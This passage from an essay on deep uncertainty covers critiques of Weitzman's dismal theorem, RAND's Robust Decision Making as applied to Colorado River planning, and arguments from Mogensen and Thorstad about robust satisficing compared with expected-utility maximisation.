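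Nordhaus also uses 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice to propose an upper limit on how much warming carbon dioxide can cause. Carbon dioxide and temperature rise and fall together in this record, partly because warming releases carbon dioxide. Attributing the whole link to carbon dioxide therefore overstates its effect, and gives an upper limit of roughly 12°C for each doubling. Weitzman had already answered that the harm could still be unlimited, because nobody knows what such temperatures would do to human welfare.

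Nordhaus's best point about Weitzman's dismal theorem is that it leaves out policy. A government cannot work out what to do from an infinite expected loss alone, and if the worst outcomes are equally likely whatever it does, they should not affect its choice.

### What remains of the theorem

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, extends the theorem to policies. Suppose that the probability density of warming by T degrees shrinks like T^(−g) at high temperatures, and that consumption shrinks like T^(−γ). Expected utility is finite only if

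g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives a g of 2, and Nordhaus's model has a γ of 2, so η would have to be below 1.5 for the expected loss to be finite. With Weitzman's steeper estimate of damage, in which γ is about 6.7, η would have to be below 1.15. The expected loss remains infinite under any policy that cannot thin the tail enough to meet this condition.

Physics may rule out such a tail for any particular date, because a more sensitive climate also takes longer to warm fully. In one simple model, warming by a given year stays below a fixed limit no matter how sensitive the climate is. But Millner notes that standard economic models keep consumption above zero even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption would fall to zero at some lower temperature, any chance of reaching that temperature makes the expected loss infinite again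 when η is 1 or more.

Millner therefore thinks the utility function is the theorem's weak point. Other reasonable functions give finite answers even with fat tails. But economists who use them must decide how bad a collapse would be, and climate data cannot settle that question.

Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for fat tails in estimates of the harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran each of three well-known models 100,000 times with different inputs. Two had thin tails. The third, with η at 1, had a tail too fat for an average to exist when they discounted future welfare by 1% a year or less, but not at 3%. They also analysed 2,786 published estimates, and they write in the paper's final version that these give the theorem "qualified support". These tests partly measure economists' own assumptions. One of the thin-tailed models, for instance,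 draws its uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits.

### Robust Decision Making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a different approach around the year 2000. They accept expected-utility maximisation when risks are well understood. For deep uncertainty, they propose Robust Decision Making:

1. Agree on goals and candidate strategies, and build a computer model of how the strategies would work.
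2. Run each strategy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without fixing a probability for any of them.
3. Use search algorithms to find the conditions in which each strategy fails.
4. Revise the strategies to cope with those conditions, look for new futures that would defeat them, and repeat.
5. Show decision-makers the trade-offs that remain.

Analysts can bring in probabilities at the end, after comparing policies across many possible futures. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes an early study that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. The study then identified which probabilities would favour each policy. The combination did better than a tax alone if severe climate damage and certain market failures were both at least moderately likely. A government could use that result without agreeing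 on exact probabilities.

One of the most extensive applications was to the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's major dams, worked with seven states on a 50-year plan, finished in 2012. Groves, Fischbach and colleagues describe RAND's part in it. The team combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures.

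The team first tested the existing plan for running the river. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a major reservoir, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The plan was vulnerable to missing this goal if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and included an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) The historical record contained conditions like these.

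The planners then tested four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package was designed to secure a reliable supply and another to protect the environment. A third combined the first two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. In the simulations, managers checked reservoir levels and recent flows each year and introduced the next measure when these fell below set limits. A package therefore cost much more in dry futures than in wet ones.

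The study set out how much reliability each package would add and at what cost, but did not choose one. It also identified measures worth starting soon because the states were unlikely to regret them. According to *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022), this was the Bureau's first use of such methods. Ten large American water utilities now recommend them, so they are usable in practice.

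### Comparing the answers

It is harder to show that the robust approach leads to better decisions. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared it with expected-utility maximisation on a simulated problem. A community benefits from activities that pollute a lake, but beyond some unknown level of pollution, algae take over and the damage may be permanent. Three versions of the robust approach recommended similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that these may be preferable to the strategy with the highest expected utility when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

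For example, suppose heavy use of the lake is worth 100 if the lake is resilient and −200 if it is fragile, while light use is worth 60 if it is resilient and 40 if it is fragile. If the community's best guess is a 10% chance that the lake is fragile, heavy use has the higher expected utility, by 70 to 58. If the chance is really 30%, light use is better, by 54 to 10. Choosing light use therefore lowers expected utility by 12 if the guess is right, but raises it by 44 if the chance is really 30%.

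But someone who maximises expected utility should account for the chance of a bad guess. If 10% and 30% are equally credible, the overall chance is 20%, and light use wins by 56 to 40. A comparison like this shows that the robust approach can correct for overconfident probabilities, but not that it beats expected utility with well-chosen probabilities, since no strategy can have a higher expected utility than the one that maximises it.

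Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also use a lake as their example but raise a different objection. Expected-utility analysis needs a single utility function, but the people who share a lake often want different things. Their disagreement is a strong practical reason to show them the trade-offs, because they may be able to agree on a plan without agreeing on how much a healthy lake is worth.

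Real cases cannot settle the question either. The Colorado basin has since had an unexpectedly long and severe drought, but nobody can rerun those years with a plan based on expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations cover how planners use and perceive these tools, not long-run results.

### When is a strategy robust enough?

People who use Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the option that gives acceptable results across the widest range of futures or of reasonable probability functions. The rule is attractive because a policy that is optimal under someone's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that fit the evidence equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad ask two questions about this rule.

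The first question is whether "the widest range" implicitly assumes probabilities. Suppose the fund's trustees think their grant could reduce the probability of extinction by anything from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁹. The long shot beats the safe bet at any figure above 10⁻¹⁴, which covers 99.999% of their estimates if they space them evenly by size, but only 45% if they space them evenly by order of magnitude. Planners face the same problem. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* warns that assumptions about how to sample futures could change which policy looks most robust.

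If exactly one of the probability functions is correct, weighting them amounts to giving each a probability of being correct. Averaging them then produces a single probability function, and the trustees are again maximising ordinary expected utility. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the trustees can avoid this on one view of imprecise probabilities, which holds that the whole set is the right response to the evidence. No single function in the set is then the correct one, so the weights are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because planners often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that correct ones exist.

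The reply fails completely when planners count futures, because only one future will happen. Counting acceptable futures equally is the same as maximising expected utility with equal probabilities and a utility of 1 for every acceptable outcome and 0 for the rest. Bostrom's maxipok rule also divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. If "acceptable" means that humanity survives, the fund should take the long shot, because the safe bet's 1,000 lives would not make any unacceptable future acceptable.

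Second, Mogensen and Thorstad ask why an agent should settle for acceptable results instead of choosing the option that is best on the largest share of probability functions, as the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. They answer by comparing probability functions to voters. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

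Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If someone offers two versions of it, one with a larger subsidy and one with a smaller, its supporters may split 30–30, and the tax alone would then win with 40%. Under approval voting, most of those supporters would vote for both versions, so one of them would still win. This matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any option into several similar ones.

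The defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed. RAND studies usually measure regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best result available in the same future. Adding an option can change that gap and therefore which of the other options ranks highest. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute standard, especially for catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

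They also admit that other voting systems might do better than approval voting without needing a standard of acceptability. The defence also gives the fund no reason to choose anything but the best option, because the fund has only two options and vote-splitting requires at least three. The fund's answer would depend on where it set the standard. If saving 1,000 lives in expectation is acceptable, the safe bet meets the standard on every estimate and wins. If the standard is 2,000, the safe bet never meets it, and the long shot wins however the trustees count their estimates.

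### From decades to millennia

The Colorado planners had a detailed model of the river's main reservoirs and a long record of its flow, and they were planning about 50 years ahead. They could check the water level every year and change course, and a mistake would cause shortages rather than permanent ruin. Climate policy is harder to correct. Weitzman points out that the climate takes centuries to respond fully to emissions, so signs of danger may appear after much of the warming has become unavoidable.

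The fund has even less evidence to work with than the planners. Nobody has tested a model of civilisation over thousands of years, no instrument measures the probability of extinction, and nobody could try again after a failure. The trustees can still look for conditions in which a plan fails, as the planners do, and pay for the plan in stages. An asteroid search suits this approach because astronomers can report how much of the sky they have covered. But the value of the search also depends on how long humanity would survive other dangers, which astronomers cannot tell the trustees.
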